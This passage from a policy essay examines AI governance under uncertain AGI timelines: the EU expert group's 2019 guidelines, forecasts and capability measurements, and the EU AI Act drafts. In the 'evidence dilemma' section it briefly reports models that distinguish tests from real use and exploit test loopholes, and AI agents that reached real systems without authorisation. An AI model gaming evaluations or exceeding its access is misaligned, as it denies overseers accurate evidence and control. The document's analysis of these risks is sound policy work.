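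People with opposite forecasts have found some common ground. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) has three co-authors who also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and ends in catastrophe. The co-authors agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI". This gives them a shared basis for guidance on present systems, though they could still disagree about when strong AGI has arrived.

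Agreement on policy can be fragile even when it looks complete. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is abnormal, since the West must not slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. It also argues that the United States should keep control over the technology's direction, which could easily conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to spread powerful AI widely.

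### Safeguards that need a forecast

The main objection to this approach is that the measures everyone accepts may be too weak. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. It believes the results would make Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant. If that is right, incident reports will help but not nearly enough. Some stronger safeguards make sense only to people who think much more capable systems are reasonably likely.

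An international ban on runaway AI self-improvement is useful only if such self-improvement could happen. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the *AI 2027* team's sequel, the United States and China agree to such a ban and verify that both obey it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write on the Effective Altruism Forum that, under this plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity would see the plan as years of difficult diplomacy to prevent something that was never going to happen.

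The case for banning the release of the most capable models' weights also depends on whether such a model could lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence. If it could, one careless release might be disastrous. If it could not, the ban would strengthen a few large companies and deprive researchers and defenders of useful tools.

The usual reply is to prepare for such measures without adopting them yet. *Radical Optionality*, a policy paper on LawAI's website, argues that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists. The paper assumes a real possibility of such AI within ten years, so it would not persuade someone who shares Floridi's view. But its argument does not depend on a specific date, or even on a belief that AGI is likely. Trained inspectors and good tests would also be useful for ordinary models,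 so less would be wasted if the forecast is wrong.

This reply works fairly well for the international ban, because governments can develop ways to inspect data centres now and decide later whether to prohibit anything. It works badly for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release, so allowing releases in the meantime assumes that the models are safe enough. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that a ban would gain little, since they estimate that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. But the value of those months depends on what the next model can do, so the argument still depends on the forecast.

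Preparation also fails if nobody recognises when to act. Drafters can reduce this risk by tying stronger duties to an observable event instead of a date. For example, guidance could require a developer to pause and undergo outside review once its models do most of the work of designing their successors. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement and a sceptic who thinks it will never happen could both accept that clause. They would still have to agree on how to measure "most of the work" and who checks.

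## What happened to AGI in the drafting of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines

Members of the HLEG, the European Commission's expert group, expected different things from AI and found it very hard to agree on a clause about AGI. The group spent nine months on its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and argued about AGI until its last meeting. The first draft named AGI as a possible long-term danger and explained how it might go wrong. The final version, published in April 2019, mentions AGI only in a footnote.

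The HLEG therefore did not simply overlook advanced AI, which may have happened with shorter codes. The best explanation for the change is that many members doubted that AGI was a real risk and the group had to adopt its text by consensus. One member blames industry, and he may be partly right, but most of his evidence concerns other topics.

### Section 5.5 of the first draft

The Commission set up the HLEG in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and campaign groups. Some already had strong views on AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the Asilomar principles. Floridi, who was sceptical about ultraintelligent machines, was also a member.

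The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December. It has a list of "critical concerns", and the last of them, section 5.5, covers "potential longer-term concerns". The section gives three examples and explains each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness means AI systems that have subjective experience. The HLEG warned that such systems might suffer in large numbers and might need rights of their own. It noted that laboratories in France, Japan and the United States were already trying to build them.
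- Artificial moral agents reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them. The HLEG feared that they would make it harder to hold humans responsible.
- Recursively self-improving AGI develops a successor that may be more powerful, which can then do the same. The HLEG warned that such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same through the process.

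The HLEG conceded that all three still seemed very distant and might be very unlikely. But the harm could be very high, so the group wanted to keep considering them and spend resources on reducing the uncertainty.

This resembles the Asilomar principle of planning for risks in proportion to their expected impact. But another footnote defines a "black swan" as an event so rare that scientists cannot compute its probability, so the HLEG could not calculate an expected impact. That leaves the more modest argument that if nobody can tell whether a very large risk is negligible, it is worth funding research to find out. This argument does not need a numerical estimate, so it avoids the false precision that Loi and colleagues later criticised.

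Even in its longest version, section 5.5 was only an aspiration on the four-level scale. It did not specify who should do or fund the research. The footnote on AGI added that research in this area should meet "safety conditions", without listing any. Neither contained a rule that a company could break, so the later cuts removed an explanation of the risk and a call for research, but no checkable duty.

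The members also reported that they had not agreed on how far the examples in section 5.5 raised concerns. They called the section "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

### From the draft to the final text

The consultation ended on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the European Commission's web page for the draft. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission but was not one of its 52 experts, calls AGI and artificial moral agents the "most blatant example" of a topic on which comments contradicted one another in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Some people wanted these concerns in the document and others wanted them out. The comments therefore did not settle the argument among the group's members, who were divided in much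 the same way.

The Center for Data Innovation's reply shows what a sceptic might have wanted from the draft. The Center is a research institute affiliated with the think tank that gave its Luddite Award to people who warned about AI. In *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it complained of a negative tone throughout the draft and asked the HLEG to separate speculative concerns from proven ones. It also criticised the draft's definition of AI for not distinguishing narrow AI from AGI. That criticism was fair for the glossary, but section 5.5 does make the distinction by describing all existing AI as specific to one domain.

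Smuha reports that the group debated AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of its last meeting before adoption. That meeting took place on 18 and 19 March 2019, and the guidelines came out on 8 April. They still have a passage on longer-term concerns, but it is much less detailed than the one in the draft.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the first chapter, on ethical purpose | In a closing section of examples, after the assessment list |
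| AGI, artificial consciousness and moral agents | In the main text, with a footnote to explain each | In a single footnote, together with superintelligence and transformative AI |
| Are they real concerns? | Distant, perhaps very unlikely, but possibly very harmful | Some people think so, but many others find them unrealistic |
| How AGI might go wrong | It could lose its alignment with human values as it improves itself | Cut |
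| Recommended response | Keep the concerns in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Keep them in view and assess them regularly |
| Disagreement among members | Stated openly at the start of the section | Visible only in the wording of the footnote |

The main text of the final version calls for attention to long-term concerns but does not identify any. The footnotes include AGI among them but do not explain why anyone worries about it. The call for regular assessment could have been useful, because someone would have had to return to the subject as the technology changed. But it is still an aspiration, since the HLEG did not specify who should carry out the assessments or how often.

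The passage's new position also matters because the HLEG moved all its critical concerns out of the three main chapters and into a closing section. Those chapters run from ethical principles to requirements to a list of questions for organisations. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a European Commission web page that was later updated, describes the self-assessment list that the HLEG completed in July 2020 as a translation of the guidelines into a checklist for developers and deployers. The list follows the seven key requirements, which range from human oversight to accountability and do not include long-term concerns. A company could therefore work through the requirements without being asked about AGI.

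The requirements may still cover quite advanced systems. In the first draft's passage on human oversight, the HLEG called for more extensive testing and stricter governance as a system's autonomy increases. The final version has a similar rule that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing it needs. That rule would apply to an AI agent that deletes a bank's files over a weekend. It does not mention AGI, and the HLEG let each organisation decide how much testing is enough, but it is more useful to a developer of highly capable systems than anything in either version of the passage on long-term concerns.

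### What the participants reported

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities in the group, gave the best-known account of the drafting in an op-ed in Der Tagesspiegel when the guidelines came out. In the excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complains that they ignore long-term risks. That complaint is slightly too strong, since the final version has a passage on those risks. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes a more precise sentence from the op-ed, in which Metzinger objects that the group destroyed the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

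Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about the dangers of AGI, was not a member of the group but helped Metzinger prepare some text late in the drafting. None of it made the final version. Häggström does not specify what the text was about, so it may not have concerned AGI. He shares Metzinger's disappointment and his view that industry uses debates about ethics to delay regulation, but because the two worked together, his agreement is not independent support.

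Metzinger probably wrote section 5.5 or influenced it heavily. He has spent much of his career on consciousness, the draft's first example, and the draft's unusual phrase "epistemic indeterminacy" also appears in a heading of an article he published almost seven years later. He was therefore well placed to know what happened, but his personal stake in the section means his account isn't neutral.

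Metzinger's later accounts put more emphasis on industry. In the interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021), he recalls that business representatives, above all, smothered more serious ethical proposals at an early stage. His examples are a plan for a professorship in the ethics of AI at every European university, and restrictions on autonomous weapons. He does not mention AGI. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) wrote that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" were still dismissing artificial consciousness when the guidelines appeared. That is much closer to section 5.5, but it concerns consciousness rather than AGI, and he blames experts as well as lobbyists.

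People who defended the guidelines mostly defended them as a whole. In *Laying down the law on AI*, the digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the expert group, supported the guidelines' values and objectives but stressed that they could only be a first step before attention turned to human rights. Metzinger himself called them the best in the world on the subject. Neither statement defends the treatment of AGI. Smuha comes closest by presenting the result as what 52 people with very different views could agree on, though she had helped to run the process and so had a reason to describe it favourably.

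### Did the members think AGI was real?

Researchers who noticed that ethics documents rarely discuss advanced AI have proposed several explanations. Hagendorff pointed to the academic disciplines of the people who write them. Corrêa and colleagues suggested that these writers may think the risks are not real, not urgent, or less urgent than other problems, or may not know about them.

The HLEG certainly knew about them. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for some other documents, such as a hospital's 2018 code, whose writers may never have come across the subject.

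The members' disciplines do not explain much here either. Smuha lists ethicists, philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and engineers among the members, so no single profession controlled the text. Metzinger and Floridi are both philosophers, but Metzinger wanted more on long-term risks, while Floridi had dismissed ultraintelligent machines in print. Hagendorff's explanation might work better for a code written only by a company's engineers or lawyers, since people from one profession are more likely to share blind spots.

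Disagreement about urgency probably played some part. The group had to write two reports and had only six months to produce its first draft of the guidelines. Section 5.5 placed its examples in the very distant future, which gave members a reason to concentrate on other things. But members who only thought the subject could wait would have had little reason to fight over it until the end of the drafting. Smuha also reports that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks, but disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents could count as such risks.

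That is the first of the four possibilities, that the risks are not real, and it fits the final text best. The footnote contrasts people who regard AGI and the other examples as long-term concerns with "many others" who find them unrealistic, as we would expect from Smuha's account. The main text keeps the general point about long-term risk, which most members accepted, and the footnote contains the examples that divided them.

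The draft may have made agreement harder by grouping AGI with two other subjects. A member could have thought it reasonable to study whether a self-improving system would keep its goals, but found talk of conscious machines with rights absurd. That member might have accepted a separate paragraph on AGI. The group could also have defined the risk by what a system does, for example by asking developers to report any model that helps to train its successor without close supervision. Members would not have needed to agree that AGI was possible, because a developer with no such model would have had nothing to report.

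### Fifty-two people and one text

The group's rules also affected the outcome. As Smuha explains, members were to adopt documents by consensus and could vote only if consensus failed. Each member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, so Metzinger and Tallinn both signed guidelines that mentioned AGI in a footnote. The consensus applied to the document as a whole, and its first page states that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

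The HLEG ended up with roughly one sentence about unspecified long-term concerns and a footnote reporting that opinions differ. Such a compromise could have arisen if some members wanted a full page on AGI, others wanted nothing, and the rest mainly wanted to finish on time. The first group would not sign a document that omitted the subject, and the second would not sign one that treated AGI as a serious prospect, but both could accept a vague sentence with a footnote.

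Deciding by consensus weakened the passage but may also have kept it in the guidelines, because members who thought AGI was unrealistic could not easily delete it over the objections of others. A simple majority vote might have removed the passage or left it unweakened, depending on which side had more members. This protection was limited, since a vote was still possible if the talks broke down, and a side that expected to lose had a reason to compromise.

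The same rule would weaken any passage that divided the members, and they were divided on more than AGI. In the draft, the HLEG reported that it had not agreed on the present-day concerns either, including identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, government scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. In his op-ed, Metzinger asked who could now develop convincing "red lines" for AI, meaning things nobody should do with it, and doubted that the HLEG's process would produce them. An explanation that applies only to AGI cannot account for this wider reluctance to prohibit anything.

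But consensus does not explain why AGI was cut back more than the other concerns. The final guidelines kept covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons in the main text, and moved only the long-term examples, including AGI, to a footnote. Many members doubted that AGI would ever exist, which probably explains the difference. With citizen scoring, they could disagree about the danger without disputing that governments could do it.

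Fewer people had to agree on the other documents that name AGI. OpenAI wrote its Charter for itself, and Yi Zeng, who had already studied the subject, led the drafting of the Beijing principles. A committed author who controls the text can include a clause on AGI even if most readers find it odd. Metzinger may have been just as committed, but he had to persuade 51 colleagues.

A short deadline made vague wording more attractive. The HLEG met only nine times before it adopted the guidelines. With more meetings, it might have explained the long-term risks better or written a clause tied to observable behaviour. Its members probably still would not have agreed on whether AGI was realistic, since more than 500 outside comments had not brought them any closer.

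### How much did industry influence the result?

Metzinger's accusation deserves to be taken seriously because he took part in the drafting and had little to gain from alienating his colleagues. In Forschung & Lehre, he describes companies that want only voluntary commitments, stage debates to gain time, and threaten to leave Europe if anyone regulates them. He told Times Higher Education that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated".

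His specific examples are less clear-cut. He calls the omission of autonomous weapons from the EU's draft AI law a success for the arms lobby. But earlier in the interview, he says some members of the HLEG preferred to leave the subject to national governments, a view someone could hold without any financial interest in weapons. The professorships would have cost public money, but a car manufacturer or a software company would have had little obvious reason to campaign against them.

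The best evidence against the view that companies drove the decision to cut AGI is a footnote by Smuha. She reports that on the most controversial points, including whether to list AGI as a concern, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". If companies had driven the decision, one would expect most of their representatives on one side and most academics and campaigners on the other. "Often" allows for exceptions, and Smuha was defending a process she had coordinated. But she refers specifically to AGI, whereas Metzinger's complaints in 2019 and 2021 are mostly about the guidelines in general.

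It is also unclear what companies would have wanted. AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of distant risks suits AI companies. If so, company representatives should have tried to keep AGI in the guidelines and cut the concerns about present-day products, but the text on AGI shrank the most. Companies may instead have disliked any frightening passage because it might put off customers. That explanation fits the result better and matches the Center for Data Innovation's complaint that a negative tone would slow the adoption of AI. But because company interests could explain either outcome, both explanations need evidence of what the company members asked for.

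The Center for Data Innovation did not get its way on points that would have mattered more to businesses. It asked the HLEG to drop transparency and explainability, which it thought could force companies to reveal source code and give up more accurate systems, but both remained in the final guidelines. The HLEG was therefore willing to keep requirements that pro-business critics regarded as expensive, even in a voluntary code. The Center is a research institute, not a company, so this does not show that industry members lacked influence inside the group.

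A passage on AGI would have barely affected most companies in 2019, because few were trying to build it and the draft placed no duty on those that were. Industry had much stronger reasons to resist firm limits on products it was already selling, and Metzinger's account is more convincing on those limits. Company representatives who disliked the tone of the AGI passage probably wanted the same cut as independent experts who thought AGI unrealistic. If so, the experts' doubts and the consensus rule might have been enough to move AGI into a footnote without any pressure from industry.

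## What guidance assumed about timelines, and how the assumptions have fared

Expert panels and government bodies often shared the HLEG's doubts about AGI. Between 2016 and 2018, they tended to assume that each AI system was built for one narrow job and that AGI was at least decades away. The assumption about narrow systems failed around 2020, although nobody had built AGI. People still dispute whether AGI is decades away, and prominent forecasts range from the early 2030s to about 2050.

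### What four documents assumed

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report of a Stanford University project to assess AI every five years for at least a century. A month later, the Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which gave the administration's view of AI policy. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) served a similar purpose for the upper house of the British Parliament. The table also includes the draft guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published in December 2018.

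| Source | Existing AI | AGI or superintelligence | What the statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, September 2016 | No "general purpose" AI exists, and each application takes years of research | Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely in the near future | A finding that AI is no imminent threat to humankind |
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | A "broad chasm" separates narrow AI from general AI | Not for "at least decades" | Advice that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy |
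| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | A tool already embedded in daily life | The members discussed superintelligence, but the summary gives no date | Attention to risks that are "far more mundane" but still pressing |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, December 2018 | All current AI is "domain-specific" | AGI seems to belong to the "very distant future" | Keeping long-term risks under review, with no duties for now |

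The White House made the most precise forecast. In the covering letter to its October 2016 report, two senior officials wrote that machines were very unlikely to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years. That period ends in October 2036, so nobody can yet confirm the forecast.

Other parts of the report make the letter look overconfident. In a footnote, the National Science and Technology Council said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away, which is not a consensus on "at least decades". It also cited a survey of AI researchers, in a passage reproduced in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Half of those surveyed thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Accepting both the letter and the survey would mean believing that AGI had very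 little chance of arriving before late 2036, then roughly an even chance of arriving in the following four years.

The Council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. It based its own date on the view of private-sector experts and on the long history of overly optimistic predictions about AI. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

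Professional societies encouraged this caution. In responses to the White House, the ACM's special interest group on AI wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about it. Both statements come from a few extracts on safety and long-term outcomes that MIRI chose from 161 responses, so the extracts do not show how common each view was.

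The documents are not fully independent of one another. Calo and Etzioni, both critics of warnings about superintelligence, were among the 17 members of the Stanford panel. The White House cited the panel's report a month after it was published.

Bodies that assumed a long timeline drew different policy conclusions from it. The HLEG still wanted to spend money on understanding AGI. The White House also supported research on longer-term capabilities, but it gave a second reason for leaving current policy alone. It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. That argument does not depend on the timeline, and it worked well in 2016, when both sides could agree on safety research. But it does not settle choices such as whether to restrict the release of model weights.

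In an interview with Wired, which MIRI also quotes, President Obama thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If it was three or five decades away, he said, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. This plan depends on the further assumption that people will recognise the warning signs and have enough time to respond.

### When one system began to do many jobs

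The Stanford panel was right that no general-purpose AI existed in 2016. Even in 2018, a typical product did one thing. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence opened its report that year with an imaginary day in which AI reads out the news, tutors a child, highlights the main points in legal documents, and answers the telephone at a bank, with footnotes pointing to a different tool for each job. A general-purpose model with a voice interface could now do all four.

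In February 2019, two months after the HLEG published its draft, OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model was trained only to predict the next word in text from the web, but it could also translate, summarise and answer questions, mostly badly. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and did many of these tasks much better when given a few examples in the prompt. ChatGPT made this kind of system available to the general public in November 2022.

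The assumption arguably failed in May 2020, less than four years after the White House report and 13 months after the final HLEG guidelines. By then a person could try out a new application in an afternoon, whereas the Stanford panel had expected this to take years of specialised research.

The four documents described the AI of their time quite accurately. The mistake was to treat that description as if it would stay true for many years. The National Science and Technology Council came closest to stating this assumption in a footnote on narrow AI, where it wrote that each application seemed to need its own methods, which had made it infeasible to turn a single narrow solution into something with general abilities.

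The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence left more room for surprise. Its panel expected AI to advance gradually, but added that small improvements in techniques, computing power or data could occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". GPT-3 fits this description fairly well, because OpenAI built it much like GPT-2 but on a far larger scale.

The panel's other forecasts overestimated progress in some areas and underestimated it in others. It expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon, but ten years later most people still drive themselves. It also expected people to concentrate on what machines could not do as well, including complex reasoning and creative expression. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems have since reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and can create photorealistic images.

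The White House also asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer. Their answers, which MIRI reproduces, fall into three groups and can now be checked.

| Suggested sign | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One system handles a wider range of less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Largely true of work on a computer, but not of housework |
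| A single method handles applications that used to need several different methods | True of language models |
| A system applies what it has learned to many new tasks, known as transfer learning | True to a large extent, since models do many jobs for which nobody specifically trained them |

A government that took its own list of signs seriously had good reason to reconsider its policy from about 2020, without waiting for anyone to announce AGI. The signs do not prove that AGI is near. The researchers offered them as guesses, and a system could show all three and still fall well short of human ability.

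The failed assumption had already influenced the guidance. The House of Lords committee advised against AI-specific regulation "at this stage" and thought existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. This is sensible for a radiology tool or a credit-scoring tool, each of which has an obvious regulator, but a chatbot that gives both medical and financial advice has none. The HLEG likewise wrote in its draft that current AI needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely, but anyone who can type a request can now set a target for a general-purpose model.

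### Is AGI still decades away?

Recent forecasts give different dates, partly because they predict different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the views of a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts conducted in late 2023. The AI Futures Project's estimate comes from its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

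| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, June 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
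| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI begins to improve itself in a loop | Within two to ten years |

The expert panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving later or never, so the panel's conditional date of 2050 is not the year by which it thought AGI more likely than not. Even without the condition, an arrival in 2050 would be consistent with the White House's 2016 forecast. If AGI arrived on the Metaculus date, that forecast would fail four years before its deadline.

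Small changes in a question's wording can affect a forecast more than the choice of forecaster. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The researchers gave this a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years after their 2047 date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, though the two questions sound similar. Forecasts also change quickly. In a similar survey in 2022, a year earlier, the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. The new date was 13 years sooner, so a document that quoted the 2022 figure was out of date within about a year.

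None of these groups has a proven method. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, so they may be unusually interested in AI. Experts may know more, but based on recent results on tests of AI ability, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its own median expert substantially underestimates progress. An estimate of 2050 is not necessarily too late, though, because a model can do very well on a test and still be unable to do a job.

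Measurements of what models can do now are a useful check on these assumptions. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by others put the doubling time at around four months.

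If a 16-hour horizon kept doubling every four months, it would pass 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little over a year. There are several reasons to be careful with this calculation:

- METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest point on the trend is a lower limit.
- A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.
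- Most of the tasks involve software, and a clear scoring rule makes them tidier than most office work.
- A model that fails half the time is not a replacement for an employee.

Estimates of how long a task AI can complete depend heavily on the reliability required. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR's table from the previous month listed a model with a horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, of more than five hours. Both figures can be right, because "reliably" is a stricter standard, and both indicate rapid growth.

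Sceptics doubt that this growth leads to AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, the trend in time horizons could continue for a while but stop before AGI. He objects to one method, however, and another could still succeed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked for signs that AI was already speeding up its own development. On his reading, performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while other measures rose. That counts against the AI Futures Project's account of rapid self-improvement more than against the Metaculus date, since the Metaculus tests do not require AI to do research.

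Bengio and colleagues do not choose between these views. They consider it plausible that progress could slow or plateau by 2030, for example because developers run short of data or energy. They think it could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. This is more useful to a drafter than "at least decades", because the drafter can check each recommendation against all three possibilities and see which ones work only if progress slows.

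### What can happen before the next revision

The OECD took five years to revise its 2019 principles. If another organisation publishes guidance that omits AGI in December 2026 and revises it in December 2031, the risk it takes depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in those five years.

A median date is not enough to work this out, so the calculation needs an assumption about the years before and after it. The simplest is that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year, as long as it has not already arrived. If the median is *T* years away, the chance that AGI is still absent halves every *T* years, like the radioactivity of a substance with a half-life of *T*. After *c* years it is 2^(−c/T). The chance that AGI has arrived is therefore:

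1 − 2^(−c/T)

For the expert panel, *T* is about 23 years, from December 2026 to the start of 2050. With *c* = 5, the formula gives a chance of about 14%, which falls to about 11% because the panel put only an 80% chance on AGI before 2100. For Metaculus, *T* is 5 years and 10 months, and the chance is about 45%.

| Time between revisions | Expert panel, after the 80% condition | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
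| 1 year | 2% | 11% |
| 2 years | 5% | 21% |
| 5 years | 11% | 45% |
| 10 years | 21% | 70% |
| 26 years, like the gap between the last two ACM codes | 43% | 95% |

The assumption of a constant chance is certainly wrong in detail. Someone who thinks AGI needs several more breakthroughs would put less weight on 2027 than on 2035, which would lower the figures for short cycles. The formula also leaves about one chance in nine that AGI arrives after 2100, a period excluded from the panel's 2050 median. Correcting for that changes the 14% to 13% and leaves the 11% unchanged. The Metaculus figure for five years cannot be much too low, because December 2031 is ten months before the median, so the chance by then must be below 50%. The figure could be too high if forecasters concentrate their probability around 2032.

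The two columns also describe different events. A system might pass the Metaculus tests in 2031 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant, so AGI would have arrived by one definition but not the other. The gap between 11% and 45% is therefore partly due to the different definitions, and not only to disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

Even the lower figure is too high for a drafter to assume that the subject can safely wait until 2031. That doesn't mean every document needs a clause on AGI. Omitting one causes harm only if the clause would have changed what someone did and nobody revises the text early. That combination is much more likely with advice to governments or frontier developers than with a hospital's purchasing code.

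Shortening the revision cycle from five years to two would cut the risk by more than half under either forecast. But revision takes staff and meetings, and an organisation that needs consensus among dozens of members may not manage it every two years.

The calculation also leaves out advances short of AGI, which have already caught drafters unprepared. Someone who judged in 2019 that AGI was very unlikely within five years would probably have been right, but GPT-3 and ChatGPT both appeared before the OECD's revision. The Stanford project's five-year schedule has a similar problem, since ChatGPT was released between the reports due in 2021 and 2026.

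An organisation can deal with this by tying reviews to an observable event as well as a fixed date, as it can with stronger duties. For example, a clause might read, "The secretariat will review this guidance within three months if a system on general sale can complete, without supervision, a week of the work this guidance covers." This would work better than Obama's plan for later generations to see AGI coming, because it gives a named body a sign to look for and a deadline. The organisation would still have to pay for regular tests, or the review might never start.

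### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe a wider form of this problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

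A regulator might have decided early on to cover only models whose initial training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers now get more of their improvements from refining models after that training and from using more computing power when models generate answers. A model below the threshold could therefore become much more capable without coming under the rule. The regulator would then have to admit that the rule was out of date, which is harder once companies have built their compliance departments around it.

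Waiting has become riskier. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so a new model can reach a very large number of people before researchers have studied its effects. They also found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. More time will therefore not necessarily bring better evidence. In 2026, AI agents under test also reached real systems without authorisation, so some evidence about the risks of testing came from actual harm.

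Some companies have already had to make release decisions without conclusive evidence about risk. In 2025, tests could not rule out that certain new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released such models with extra safeguards. This was a compromise between withholding the models until the question was settled and assuming they were safe because no one had proved otherwise. A developer can relax a safeguard later if the worry proves mistaken.

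An organisation can correct its guidance without going through a legislature, so it can act on weaker evidence than a lawmaker needs. But it loses most of that advantage if nobody is responsible for making corrections. In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence called its guidelines a "living document" that needed regular updates to keep up with the technology, but it did not say how often. Members who could not agree on whether AGI was realistic might still have agreed on a date to revisit the question.

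## Whether guidance written for particular uses can cover general-purpose models

Setting a date to revise an AI ethics code helps only if the drafters know what to change. Most early codes were written for particular uses. That approach works poorly for a general-purpose model because the developer does not know how customers will use the model, and customers cannot inspect it.

Drafters can make the customer responsible for everything, give the developer its own duties, or divide the duties and require the developer to pass on information. The EU considered all three options while writing its AI Act, and the drafts show the problems with each in unusual detail. The Act is binding law, but companies now comply with it largely by following non-binding guidance.

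### Six versions of one law

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its April 2021 proposal set out a risk-based approach. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI, place strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and place few on the rest. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its "intended purpose", which the provider (roughly, the company that sells the system) stated in its own instructions and advertising. The proposal had no provisions on general-purpose systems.

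| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | Exempt, but anyone who uses such a system for a covered purpose becomes its provider |
| May 2022 | French presidency's draft | Some high-risk duties for systems that people may use in high-risk ways |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Similar, with the details left to the Commission |
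| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on developers of "foundation models", whatever the use |
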